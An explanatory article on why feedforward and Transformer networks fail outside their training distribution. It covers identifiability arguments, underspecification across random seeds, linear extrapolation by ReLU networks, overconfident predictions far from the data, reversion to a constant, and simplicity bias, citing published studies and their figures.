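# Why feedforward and Transformer networks fit their training distribution and fail to extrapolate beyond it

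## What it means to fit a distribution and fail outside it

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Trained networks often predict accurately on new examples that resemble the training examples, and badly on examples that differ in ways a person would handle easily, such as larger numbers, a longer list, or a familiar animal against an unfamiliar background. Accuracy on the first kind of example is called in-distribution generalisation, and accuracy on the second kind is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. The problem has been known since at least 1992, when two studies cited in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed simple networks failing to extrapolate even simple polynomials.

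### The networks and their training

The simplest network considered here is the feedforward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP). It passes a list of numbers once through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. A common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An MLP with ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks.

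The Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) as input and represents each token as a list of numbers. For each token, attention computes a weighted average of numbers taken from the other tokens, with positive weights that sum to one. Attention alone ignores the order of the tokens, so positional encoding supplies it, for example by adding numbers to each token that depend on its position. Layer normalisation rescales each token's list to a standard mean and spread. Between the attention layers, small MLPs process each token separately.

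Gradient descent is the usual way to train feedforward and Transformer networks. A loss function, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer, measures how wrong the network is on the training examples. The gradient gives the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this many thousands of times. A number called the random seed determines the weights' random starting values and the order of the training examples.

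Unlike feedforward networks and Transformers, implicit networks have no fixed stack of layers. Their hidden state is the solution of an equation in which that state appears on both sides. A computer finds the solution by repeating one step until the state stops changing, so the amount of computation can vary with the input. Decugis, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *The Extrapolation Power of Implicit Models*, compared these networks with MLPs and Transformers on data outside the training range and argued that the adaptable depth helps implicit networks extrapolate.

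### Two senses of overfitting

Training examples come from a probability distribution, whose support is the set of inputs it can produce. The standard way to test a trained network is to measure its error on examples set aside before training. These examples come from the same distribution, so the test measures only in-distribution error.

Testing a network on fresh examples from its training distribution can reveal overfitting in the classical sense, where the error is low on the training examples but high on the fresh ones. This typically happens because the network has memorised noise. More data of the same kind usually helps, as does a smaller network.

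A network that fits its training distribution and fails outside it has a low error on its training examples and on fresh examples from the same distribution, but a high error elsewhere. Testing it on held-out examples from that distribution therefore doesn't reveal the failure. Some researchers call this overfitting too. Decugis and colleagues, for example, describe MLPs and Transformers as models that "overfit to the training distribution". The term can wrongly suggest that more data of the same kind is the remedy, when a million more examples from the same distribution may leave the error elsewhere unchanged.

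Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish an "interpolation regime" from a "saturation regime". In the interpolation regime, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and the open question is whether the one that training found also has a low test loss. In the saturation regime, the test loss has also reached its minimum, but many different functions share that minimum and it is unclear how they differ. They argue that large language models are in the saturation regime.

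To measure the error elsewhere one has to say where elsewhere is. Xu and colleagues give a definition. Let X be the whole domain of interest, D the support of the training distribution, g the true function and f the trained network. Let P be a distribution over the inputs that are in X and outside D, and let ℓ be a loss function. The extrapolation error of f is then

E[ ℓ( f(x), g(x) ) ], with x drawn from P.

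The classical theory of generalisation covers the case where D and X coincide, leaving nothing outside D for P to cover. Under the definition, extrapolation error also depends on P. A network may do well just past the edge of its data and very badly further out, so a single figure for "OOD performance" means little without knowing the test distribution.

### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of inputs in use. Three kinds matter most for explaining how networks fail.

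Test inputs may fall outside the range of the training data. Decugis and colleagues trained networks on the identity function, which returns its ten input numbers unchanged, then tested them on ranges that widened from ±5 (zero shift) to ±205. The errors of the MLP and the Transformer grew with the range. The task is a good example because there is nothing to work out, yet a network can return the numbers it was trained on almost perfectly without having learned the rule "return the input".

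The correlation between a cue and the label may change after training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images. In practice, the network would be used on lesions that doctors had not yet marked. The ink is a spurious feature, or shortcut, and the appearance of the lesion is the core feature, which determines the label both in training and afterwards.

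An input can also fall outside the training distribution by being larger or longer than the training examples. Suppose a network learns to pick out the largest number in lists of up to ten numbers between 0 and 1, and then receives a list of a thousand numbers from the same range. Only the length of the list is new. Xu and colleagues study a version of this with graphs (sets of nodes joined by edges), where a network trained on small graphs has to find shortest paths in larger ones. Success on sequences longer than those in training is called length generalisation.

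Real cases mix these kinds of shift. When a network trained to add ten numbers is tested on a hundred, both the input length and the size of the answer are greater than in training.

A correlation can change without taking the inputs outside the support of the training distribution. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A camel on grass is then a combination of features that the training distribution never produces, so a prediction about it is extrapolation in the strict sense. Reweighting the existing examples cannot add that combination. If one photograph in a hundred shows a camel on grass, the combination lies inside the support, and the shift changes only how often it appears. The network may still fail on it, but the training data now contain evidence against the shortcut, and a different training method could make more use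 of that evidence.

### Why the training data leave the rest open

Take two functions of one number:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x + c · max(0, x − 1)

Let f(x) = x and g(x) = x + c·max(0, x − 1), where c can be any number. For x between 0 and 1, the max term is zero and the two functions are identical. Above 1, they differ by c(x − 1), so g(2) = 2 + c can take any value. If all the training inputs lie in [0, 1], every choice of c gives the same training loss and the same loss on held-out examples from that interval, and a larger sample from [0, 1] would not change this.

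Gradient descent does not favor f over g either. On positive inputs, g is a small ReLU network with two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), and c is the weight on the second unit. The derivative of the output with respect to c is max(0, x − 1), which is zero on all the training data, so c keeps its random starting value throughout training. A penalty on large weights, which many training procedures include, would pull c towards zero and so produce f, but it would do this even if g had generated the data.

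The straight line f is often the more sensible guess, but a tax whose rate rises above a threshold has the shape of g. Someone who had seen only incomes below the threshold, and the tax due on them, could not tell that the rate changes. The preference for the straight line may well be a good one, but it has to come from somewhere other than the data.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, turn this into a general argument that covers noisy data and functions that agree only approximately. They call it a problem of identifiability: whether observations suffice to determine the process that produced them. Consider two candidate processes whose typical (root-mean-square) difference over the training window is at most ε. Someone collects n observations from the window, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and has to name the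 process they came from. Whatever rule that person uses, its success rate on the less favourable of the two candidates is at most

Φ( √n · ε / 2σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, equal to one half at zero and close to one for large values.

The proof starts with fixed inputs. Under each candidate, the observed outputs then follow a normal distribution, and the two distributions have the same spread but different centres. The best possible test between them compares likelihoods, and its success rate depends only on the distance between the centres divided by the noise. The bound follows from averaging over random inputs, because the typical gap is at most ε. It applies to cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data and scores the network on it, and to any comparison of training losses, because both use only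 observations from inside the window.

For f and g above, ε is zero and the bound is Φ(0), or one half, so no number of observations makes it possible to tell them apart better than chance. Aguilar and colleagues use the same kinked function in their proofs. Their other main example is smoother and compares the sine function with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, a sum of powers of x that approximates the sine near zero. The two differ by about 0.0016 between −π and π, and by about 230 between π and 3π. With noise of 0.1 and 100 observations from between −π and π, the probability of telling them apart correctly is at most 53 per cent. With 40,000 observations, the bound rises to about 95 per cent.

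The second figure shows the theorem's limit. When noise is low or data plentiful, the bound approaches one and rules nothing out. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge this, and several of their own experiments fall in this regime. They argue that in practice many near-equivalent candidates remain, and that selecting among them by in-window error still goes wrong. This claim is empirical and weaker than the proof. The exact tie between f and g doesn't depend on it, because the tie holds at any noise level, including zero.

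The identifiability argument resembles the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learning method beats any other when averaged over all conceivable target functions. Those theorems assume that the target can be an arbitrary lookup table, so they no longer apply once we assume that it is smooth or simple. The identifiability argument needs only two candidate functions, and both can be smooth. The sine and its polynomial are both infinitely differentiable and have short formulas, so assuming smoothness does not rule out either one.

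Data from beyond the window does help. Set c = 1 in the example and take ten observations between x = 1 and x = 1.5, with noise of 0.1. The typical gap there is about 0.29, so a likelihood test on those ten points would almost always distinguish f from g correctly. Aguilar and colleagues show that, in general, the typical gap on the new strip must reach ε once the strip is √3 · ε / r wide, where r is the rate at which the candidates diverge past the boundary. However, the extra observations can distinguish only candidates that diverge before the strip ends. A function that matches f up to a kink at x = 1.5 fits them all as well as f does. The other remedy Aguilar and colleagues give is to build an assumption about the process into the network's inputs, using feature maps such as sines and cosines for a periodic target.

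### Equally accurate networks that disagree

Different continuations are possible, as argued above, but ordinary training may not produce them. In a 2020 paper that is now the standard historical reference, D'Amour and colleagues looked for evidence that it does. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same error on held-out data from the training distribution.

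The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a model of an epidemic with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average duration of an infection D. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. Infections grow at 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 a day and D is 10 days, but also if β is 0.7 a day and D is 2 days, so the early curves coincide. Yet in the standard equations, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and under 5 per cent at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

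They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard deep network for classifying images, on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the random seed between copies. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on a much bigger collection. The table gives the copies' mean accuracy on ordinary test images, on images with artificial corruptions at the highest intensity, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The standard deviation across copies is in brackets.

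| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.759 (0.001) | 0.862 (0.001) |
| Pixelated | 0.197 (0.024) | 0.555 (0.008) |
| Contrast changed | 0.091 (0.008) | 0.462 (0.019) |
| Motion blur | 0.100 (0.007) | 0.515 (0.008) |
| Brightness changed | 0.607 (0.003) | 0.723 (0.002) |
| ObjectNet | 0.259 (0.002) | 0.520 (0.005) |

Copies that performed almost identically on ordinary images differed much more on some of the corrupted ones. For ResNet-50, the spread on pixelated images was 24 times the spread on ordinary images. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor guide to its accuracy on corrupted ones.

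However, the differences between seeds were small compared with the overall drop. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between seeds. The seed accounts for the differences between copies, but the drop common to all of them must come from things they share, such as the architecture, the data and the training procedure. D'Amour and colleagues describe changing the seed as a conservative indicator of how much possible predictors vary, so networks with equal ordinary accuracy could differ by much more than these copies did.

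D'Amour and colleagues ran the same experiment on BERT, an early Transformer language model. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times, producing 100 models that identify which noun a pronoun refers to. The models' accuracy ranged only from 0.960 to 0.965. But the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some models relied on the stereotype as a shortcut much more than others.

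Underspecification differs from the surgical ink problem. The ink carried information about the doctors' judgement that the image itself may have lacked, so the most accurate predictor on the training distribution had to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, in which the wrong behaviour gives the best training performance. In an underspecified problem, a predictor that relies on the core feature does just as well in training as one that relies on the shortcut, and the details of the training procedure determine which one results.

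Reizinger and colleagues used a Transformer language model to show that loss on the training distribution does not determine behaviour outside it. They trained the model on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in the training distribution, and the training loss does not constrain how the model completes it. The completion "bb" would still make the counts match. On eight-symbol prompts that broke the second rule, the model made the counts match in 43.7 per cent of cases, averaged over 20 seeds. Two further models, one trained with an extra signal that favoured matching the counts and one with a signal against it, reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently on these prompts.

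Few prompts have a probability of exactly zero for a model trained on a large part of the internet, so Reizinger and colleagues also consider prompts that are merely very rare. They prove, under assumptions about the training distribution, that for any model capable of in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt), there is another model whose loss is arbitrarily close to the first model's but which gives the wrong answer once the prompt is long enough. This is possible because the loss weights each sequence by its probability, so changing a model's predictions only on very improbable sequences barely changes its loss. The proof gives no reason to think that training would find such a model, and trained language models do learn in context.

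More recent work has studied variation between seeds in other settings, mostly without a distribution shift. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of language models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more similar again, but the smaller models' never did. Agreement was less reliable on infrequent tokens, for which the training data provide the least evidence. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much more evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another when variation between seeds is taken into account. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies guarantees that small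 changes to an input leave the prediction unchanged. Seeds that did well on one test set of handwritten digits also did well on another, with a correlation of at least 96.6 per cent, but for images of frost on Mars the correlation fell as low as 31.1 per cent. Choosing the seed that does best on the available data is therefore an unreliable way to get a robust network.

### What decides the behaviour outside the data

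Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one function rather than others that fit the training data equally well. It includes the architecture, the distribution of starting weights, the path that gradient descent takes, any penalty on large weights, and the way the inputs are represented. Reizinger and colleagues attribute their 43.7 per cent figure to inductive bias, since the loss could not have produced it.

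Xu and colleagues point out that gradient descent tightly constrains what a network predicts outside its training data, even though a network with enough units can approximate almost any function. The shared fall in accuracy across 50 seeds is consistent with this inductive bias. For a ReLU network trained by gradient descent, we can describe in some detail the shape of the function past the last training point.

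## How ReLU networks continue a function beyond the data

A ReLU network's graph bends only where a unit's input crosses zero, which switches the unit on or off. These bends divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and in each region the network computes a single linear function plus a constant.

In a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, each hidden unit adds at most one kink to the graph. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with twelve hidden units on x² between −3 and 3 and counted the kinks where the slope changed by more than 0.05. With 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced training points, they counted 10, 10, 11 and 12 kinks, while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra data improved the fit mainly by moving the kinks to better positions. Beyond the outermost kink on either side, the network's graph is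 a straight line.

The same holds with many inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, consider a ray that starts at the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so the ray cannot leave a region and return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves, and from there on the network is exactly linear along the ray. This argument covers every ReLU network, trained or not, but it doesn't establish where the last kink is, which could be just past the data or far beyond it.

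### How soon the network becomes linear

To find the distance, Xu and colleagues had to take training into account. They worked in the neural-tangent-kernel (NTK) regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, the starting weights are random with a particular scaling, and gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps. Each weight then needs to move only very slightly to fit the data, so the gradient of the output with respect to the weights stays constant during training. The inner product of the gradients at two inputs x and x′ is the kernel K(x, x′). It measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction at the other. Averaged over the random starting weights, the trained network's prediction is

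f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs and the numbers a₁ to aₙ make f fit the training outputs. What the network does outside the data therefore depends on the shape of K there.

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues concerns a two-layer ReLU network trained in this regime with the squared loss. Take any direction v from the origin and move outwards along the points tv. For any step h > 0,

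[ f((t + h)v) − f(tv) ] / h → β as t → ∞,

where β is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the slope and β shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so going twice as far out halves the bound on it.

The proof tracks which units are on as t grows. A unit with input weights w and added constant b is on at the point tv if w·(tv) + b is positive, or equivalently if w·v + b/t is positive. When t is large, b/t is negligible and the sign of w·v alone determines whether the unit is on. The share of units for which b/t still matters is at most a constant divided by t. The other units no longer switch on or off as t grows, so each contributes a straight line.

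Real networks are finite and often deeper than two layers, so Xu and colleagues also measured the effect in experiments. They trained networks on more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and settings, with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer. They then fitted straight lines to each network's predictions along 5,000 random directions, from the edge of the training data out to ten times the training range. According to the paper's main text, R², which equals 1 for a perfect linear fit, was above 0.99 in every case. The appendix gives the more careful figure of over 96 per cent of cases. A line fitted to x² between 1 and 11 has an R² of about 0.955, so 0.99 is a stricter test than it may look, though it allows some curvature.

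A network that becomes linear this soon can match only targets that are close to linear along each ray from the origin. When Xu and colleagues trained networks on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions of up to eight inputs, the networks failed outside the training range. Networks trained on linear targets did well there across many settings. With suitable settings, networks also succeeded on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which has kinks but is linear along any ray from the origin.

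### What this does to x²

Suppose a network has learned x² almost perfectly on [−1, 1]. The slope of x² at x = 1 is 2. If the network continues with that slope, it predicts 1 + 2(x − 1), or 2x − 1. At x = 3 this gives 5 instead of 9, and at x = 10 it gives 19 instead of 100. The error is (x − 1)². A better fit inside the interval would not reduce it, because the line already has the right value and slope at the edge.

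In practice, β is often close to the slope at the edge, although Theorem 1 does not imply that they are equal. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, with five random seeds each. The networks typically continued the local trend near the boundary of the data.

For some targets the error can grow more slowly. Hong and Kratsios (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning via Optimal Approximation*, prove that for any function whose slope never exceeds some number L, there is a ReLU network whose error outside the unit cube is at most about L times the distance to the cube, plus a small error carried over from inside. The theorem doesn't cover x², whose slope keeps rising, and it doesn't show that gradient descent would find such a network.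 *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives how far beyond the training domain stable extrapolation is possible, depending on how regular the target is. It also points to a growing body of work in scientific computing where trained networks generalised much further from their data than pessimistic guarantees imply. Linear continuation can therefore give useful predictions for some distance past the edge of the data, especially where the target curves gently.

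### When the network gets a linear target right

Whether a ReLU network extrapolates correctly depends on the training data, even when the target is linear. Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues shows that a two-layer ReLU network in the NTK regime can learn a linear function everywhere if the support of the training distribution contains a connected set that meets every direction from the origin. Under this condition, the network's prediction at any point converges in probability to the true value as the number of training examples grows. A cube around the origin meets the condition, but a cube in which every coordinate is positive does not.

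The training data must cover every direction because examples on one side of the origin provide little information about the slope on the other. If we ignore the constants added in each layer, a unit that is on for an input x is off for −x, so the two inputs train complementary halves of the units. Xu and colleagues also prove that 2d examples are enough for a network with d inputs if the examples consist of d perpendicular vectors and their opposites. To check this, they computed the infinitely wide network's predictions directly for 100 such training sets, and the test error was zero up to machine precision.

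Ordinary networks behaved in line with the theorem. Xu and colleagues trained them on linear functions of 1, 2 or 32 inputs, with training values up to 5 or 10 in size and test values up to 20 or 50. The extrapolation error was small when the training data covered all directions. It was much larger when the training data held one input at 0.1 or limited some inputs to only positive or only negative values.

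To recover a linear function, a ReLU network needs training inputs on both the positive and negative sides, because its slope can differ between them. Ordinary linear regression uses the same coefficients everywhere, so positive inputs alone are enough, provided they span the input space.

Xu and colleagues connect Theorem 2 to missing combinations of features, such as the camel outside the desert. Without that combination, the training data leave out a direction, so the theorem's condition fails and the network may extrapolate wrongly. This is more an analogy than an application of the theorem, since a photograph's label is not a linear function of its pixels. The network may also extrapolate correctly when the condition fails, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Its prediction on the missing combination depends on which feature it learned to rely on during training.

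### Small slope errors

Theorem 2 applies in the limit of unlimited data. With finite data, the learned slope is usually slightly off, and the error grows with distance. Suppose the target is y = x and the network has learned a slope of 1.01. At x = 5 the error is 0.05, which is easy to overlook. At x = 200, near the edge of the widest range on which Decugis and colleagues tested the identity function, the error is 2.

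If a network learns y = x with a slope that is 1 per cent too steep, its squared error grows with the square of x, from 0.0025 at x = 5 to 4 at x = 200 and 16 at x = 400. A squared error that rises on ever wider test ranges therefore does not prove that a network has learned the wrong kind of function.

Xu and colleagues report the mean absolute percentage error, which stays at 1 per cent in this example no matter how large x becomes, while the squared error grows with x. Which measure is relevant depends on whether the application can tolerate an error proportional to the answer.

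### Other activation functions and layer normalisation

Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. Tanh and the sigmoid are S-shaped curves that level off on both sides, so a network that combines a finite number of them in its last hidden layer has a bounded output. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) compares them with ReLU on the settlement of soil under a load, which slows over time and approaches a limit. The networks were trained on the first two years and predicted settlement up to year 10. All three fitted the training data to within about 2 to 3 mm. The ReLU network kept rising and was 190 mm too high at year 10, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 104 mm over the extrapolation period. The tanh and sigmoid networks had a typical error of 32 mm. They did better because the true curve also levels off,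 but they levelled off too early.

It is less clear how soon such networks flatten. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) states, as an informal proposition, that tanh and sigmoid networks converge exponentially to a constant as they approach the border of the training domain. A measurement by Rocha and colleagues suggests that the flattening can come later. Their sigmoid network, trained on x² between −3 and 3, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Since x² is only 9 at the border, the output evidently kept rising well past the data. Each unit saturates at its own point, and the plateau depends on the sum of the units' contributions once all have saturated.

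Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when the activation function resembles the target function. Tanh networks extrapolated tanh targets when the training range was wide enough, but did not extrapolate other functions. Two-layer networks with the activation z² extrapolated quadratic targets, but four-layer ones failed because each additional layer raises the degree of the polynomial the network computes. Choosing the activation this way requires knowing the form of the target function beforehand.

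GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many Transformers use, is a case where looking at a single unit is misleading. The function is xΦ(x), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It approaches x for large positive inputs and zero for large negative ones. One might expect a GELU network to grow without limit on one side and flatten on the other. Rocha and colleagues found that it usually grows on both. Units with positive input weights are active far to the right and units with negative ones far to the left, and a network that fits x² normally needs both. The simplest example is a pair of units with input weights 1 and −1. Their outputs add up to

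xΦ(x) − xΦ(−x) = x(2Φ(x) − 1),

which approaches |x| in both directions.

In a network of 64 GELU units trained on x² between −3 and 3, Rocha and colleagues counted 34 positive input weights and 30 negative ones. Far outside that range, the network's slope was 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 and x = −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, while the true value at both points is 40,000. Of 15 networks with 4 to 128 units, 14 diverged on both sides. The exception had only positive input weights and fit worst among the networks of its width. These are small networks with one hidden layer and a symmetrical target, so the figures do not carry over directly to a Transformer, but they show that a smooth activation does not prevent linear growth. Between −6 and 6, however, the GELU network followed x² more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did.

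Layer normalisation has a much larger effect. It rescales a layer's numbers to a standard spread, so multiplying them all by a hundred doesn't change the result. Ziomek and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide, fully connected network with ReLU-like activations and no layer normalisation has an unbounded average output, over random starting weights, for some finite training sets. With at least one normalisation layer anywhere in the network, the average output is bounded for every training set. The proof depends on gradient descent. They also show that some weights fit the training data perfectly and still produce arbitrarily large outputs despite the normalisation.

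Ziomek and colleagues tested layer normalisation on a protein dataset, training on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and predicting a structural measurement for larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation reached an R² of 0.50 on the larger proteins, compared with 0.31 without it. On the smaller proteins the scores were close, at about 0.60 and 0.58. Layer normalisation bounds the network's output, which is not always an advantage. On a straight-line target, the normalised networks soon levelled off, while the plain ReLU network correctly continued the line. The researchers write that they do not claim to have solved extrapolation.

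### Confident predictions far from the data

A classifier turns its outputs into probabilities. For each class k it computes a score f_k(x), and the softmax function converts the scores to

p_k = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_r exp(f_r(x)).

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. A ReLU network's scores become linear far out along any ray, normally with different slopes, so the gaps between them grow without limit. Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their scores is 0.1 times the distance along the ray. At distance 50 the gap is 5 and the confidence is 99.3 per cent. At distance 100 the gap is 10 and the confidence is 99.995 per cent.

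Hein and colleagues prove that, in a ReLU classifier, the confidence in some class tends to 1 as almost any input x is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in any region, and they expect ordinary trained networks to meet this condition. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all the scores by a constant, doesn't prevent the effect. Confidence still tends to 1, but x has to be multiplied by a larger number to reach the same level.

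The theorem applies to inputs that can grow indefinitely, but the pixel values of an image are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs). The table gives each classifier's mean confidence on its own test images and on smoothed noise. The last column gives the median factor by which the researchers had to multiply an image of random noise before the confidence reached 99.9 per cent.

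| Trained on | Own test images | Smoothed noise | Factor for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 9.9 |

Multiplying the pixel values by modest factors was enough to produce high confidence. Most of the scaled images had values outside the permitted range, but after Hein and colleagues clipped them to that range, the classifiers were still more than 95 per cent confident on at least 98.7 per cent of them. When the noise images were given small changes chosen to raise confidence, mean confidence reached 1.000 on all four datasets.

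The table also shows, however, that without any enlargement or search, all four classifiers were less confident on noise than on their own test images. They were still far too confident. On CIFAR-10, the confidence on noise was 0.825, while an even guess among the ten classes would have a confidence of 0.1.

### Reversion to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, made a general hypothesis of this fall. They argue that as high-dimensional inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions tend towards the best constant answer, the one that someone would give who knew the training labels but could not see the input:

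f* = the constant f that minimises (1/N) Σ ℓ(f, yᵢ),

where y₁ to y_N are the training labels and ℓ is the loss. For the squared loss this is the average label. For the usual classification loss it is the frequency of each class in the training data, which normally means low confidence.

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on seven image training datasets and one text training dataset, using convolutional networks for the images and DistilBERT, a small Transformer, for the text. The shifts included blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs, sketches and artistic renderings of ImageNet objects, and clip art in place of product photos. They also included new subtypes of familiar animals and objects, skin images from other countries, and Amazon reviews by different users. To measure the size of a shift, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the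 training inputs and recorded its confidence. The larger the shift by this measure, the closer the networks' predictions came to the best constant answer. The trend held for three different loss functions.

One of those loss functions trains networks to predict both a value and its uncertainty. The best constant answer under this loss has a high uncertainty, and the predicted uncertainty rose on unfamiliar inputs. This helps to exclude the simpler explanation that the outputs shrink towards zero.

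Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the inner layers. In a trained network, each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions in feature space, and training inputs produce features mostly along those directions. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that are less aligned with them, so multiplying by the weights gives smaller numbers, and the shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer. The output then comes mainly from the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues computed the output from these constants alone, it was close to the best constant answer. They also prove that a version of this shrinkage occurs in deep ReLU networks without added constants, where training drives each layer's weights towards a single direction. If a constant is added to the final layer, they show that the training examples nearest the decision boundary determine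 its value, so it matches the best constant answer only if the labels of those examples are typical of the whole training set.

The tendency has exceptions. On digits deliberately altered to fool an MNIST classifier, the features grew instead of shrinking, and the predictions moved away from the constant answer. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces predicted ages closer to the average when the photographs were blurred, but higher ages when Kang and colleagues added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Their measure of shift can also give a high score to a subset of the training data with one conspicuous characteristic, even though the network would do well on that subset.

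A network that reverts to a constant outside its training distribution is cautious only if that constant is a cautious answer. Kang and colleagues gave a classifier a reward of 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, guessing without looking at the input gives an average reward of −3.5, so the best constant answer is to abstain. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the distribution shift grew. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right label in its training data.

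### Which shift each result covers

The theorems of Hein and colleagues and of Kang and colleagues can both be true of the same network because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues enlarge an input without limit while keeping its direction fixed. Kang and colleagues mostly change the content of inputs while keeping them at an ordinary size, and their proof is limited to inputs of length at most 1. In the networks it covers, which have ReLUs and no added constants, doubling an input doubles the output, so an input whose features have shrunk to a hundredth of their normal size regains its influence if it is made a hundred times larger.

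Later work has proposed further reasons for the difference. Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim of divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. They point out that softmax probabilities cannot diverge, but a probability can still approach 1, which is the failure Hein and colleagues describe. Normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, since Kang and colleagues saw similar shrinkage in networks with and without it. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that the number of input dimensions matters. When it is very large, the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network is nearly constant until the inputs become quite large, and most pairs of training inputs are almost perpendicular, which makes the conditions for their divergence theorem unlikely to hold.

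A plain ReLU network's output is more likely to grow linearly beyond the data when the task is regression on a few unbounded quantities, such as time or load. For images that are blurred or drawn in a new style, the output is more likely to move somewhat towards the average. A photograph of a camel on grass fits neither case. The input has an ordinary magnitude, and the grass may produce strong, familiar features if the cows in the training photographs stood on grass. The network could then confidently answer "cow" because it learned to use those features, much as a network predicted older ages for the noisy faces.

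## Why gradient descent learns the simpler, spurious feature first

When nearly all the camels in the training photographs stand on sand and nearly all the cows on grass, the background predicts the label almost as well as the animal's shape does. Networks trained by gradient descent often learn the simpler feature first, in this case the background, and sometimes never learn the other. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

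Simplicity bias, a preference for simple functions, is a common explanation of why a large network predicts new examples from its training distribution well, even though it could memorise its training examples one by one. The same bias is harmful when the simplest predictive feature is spurious.

### Networks that used only the simplest feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) defines a feature's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that predicts the label as well as the feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece because it is negative for one class and positive for the other. A "5-slab" feature needs four because the two classes alternate in five bands along a line.

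They then built a dataset with one linear feature and 49 independent 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. To find out which features a trained network used, they replaced a feature's values in the test examples with values drawn at random from other examples, which removed any information about the label. Randomizing the linear feature left the networks unable to tell the classes apart, while randomizing all 49 slab features at once barely changed their outputs. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a fully connected network given 249 slab features.

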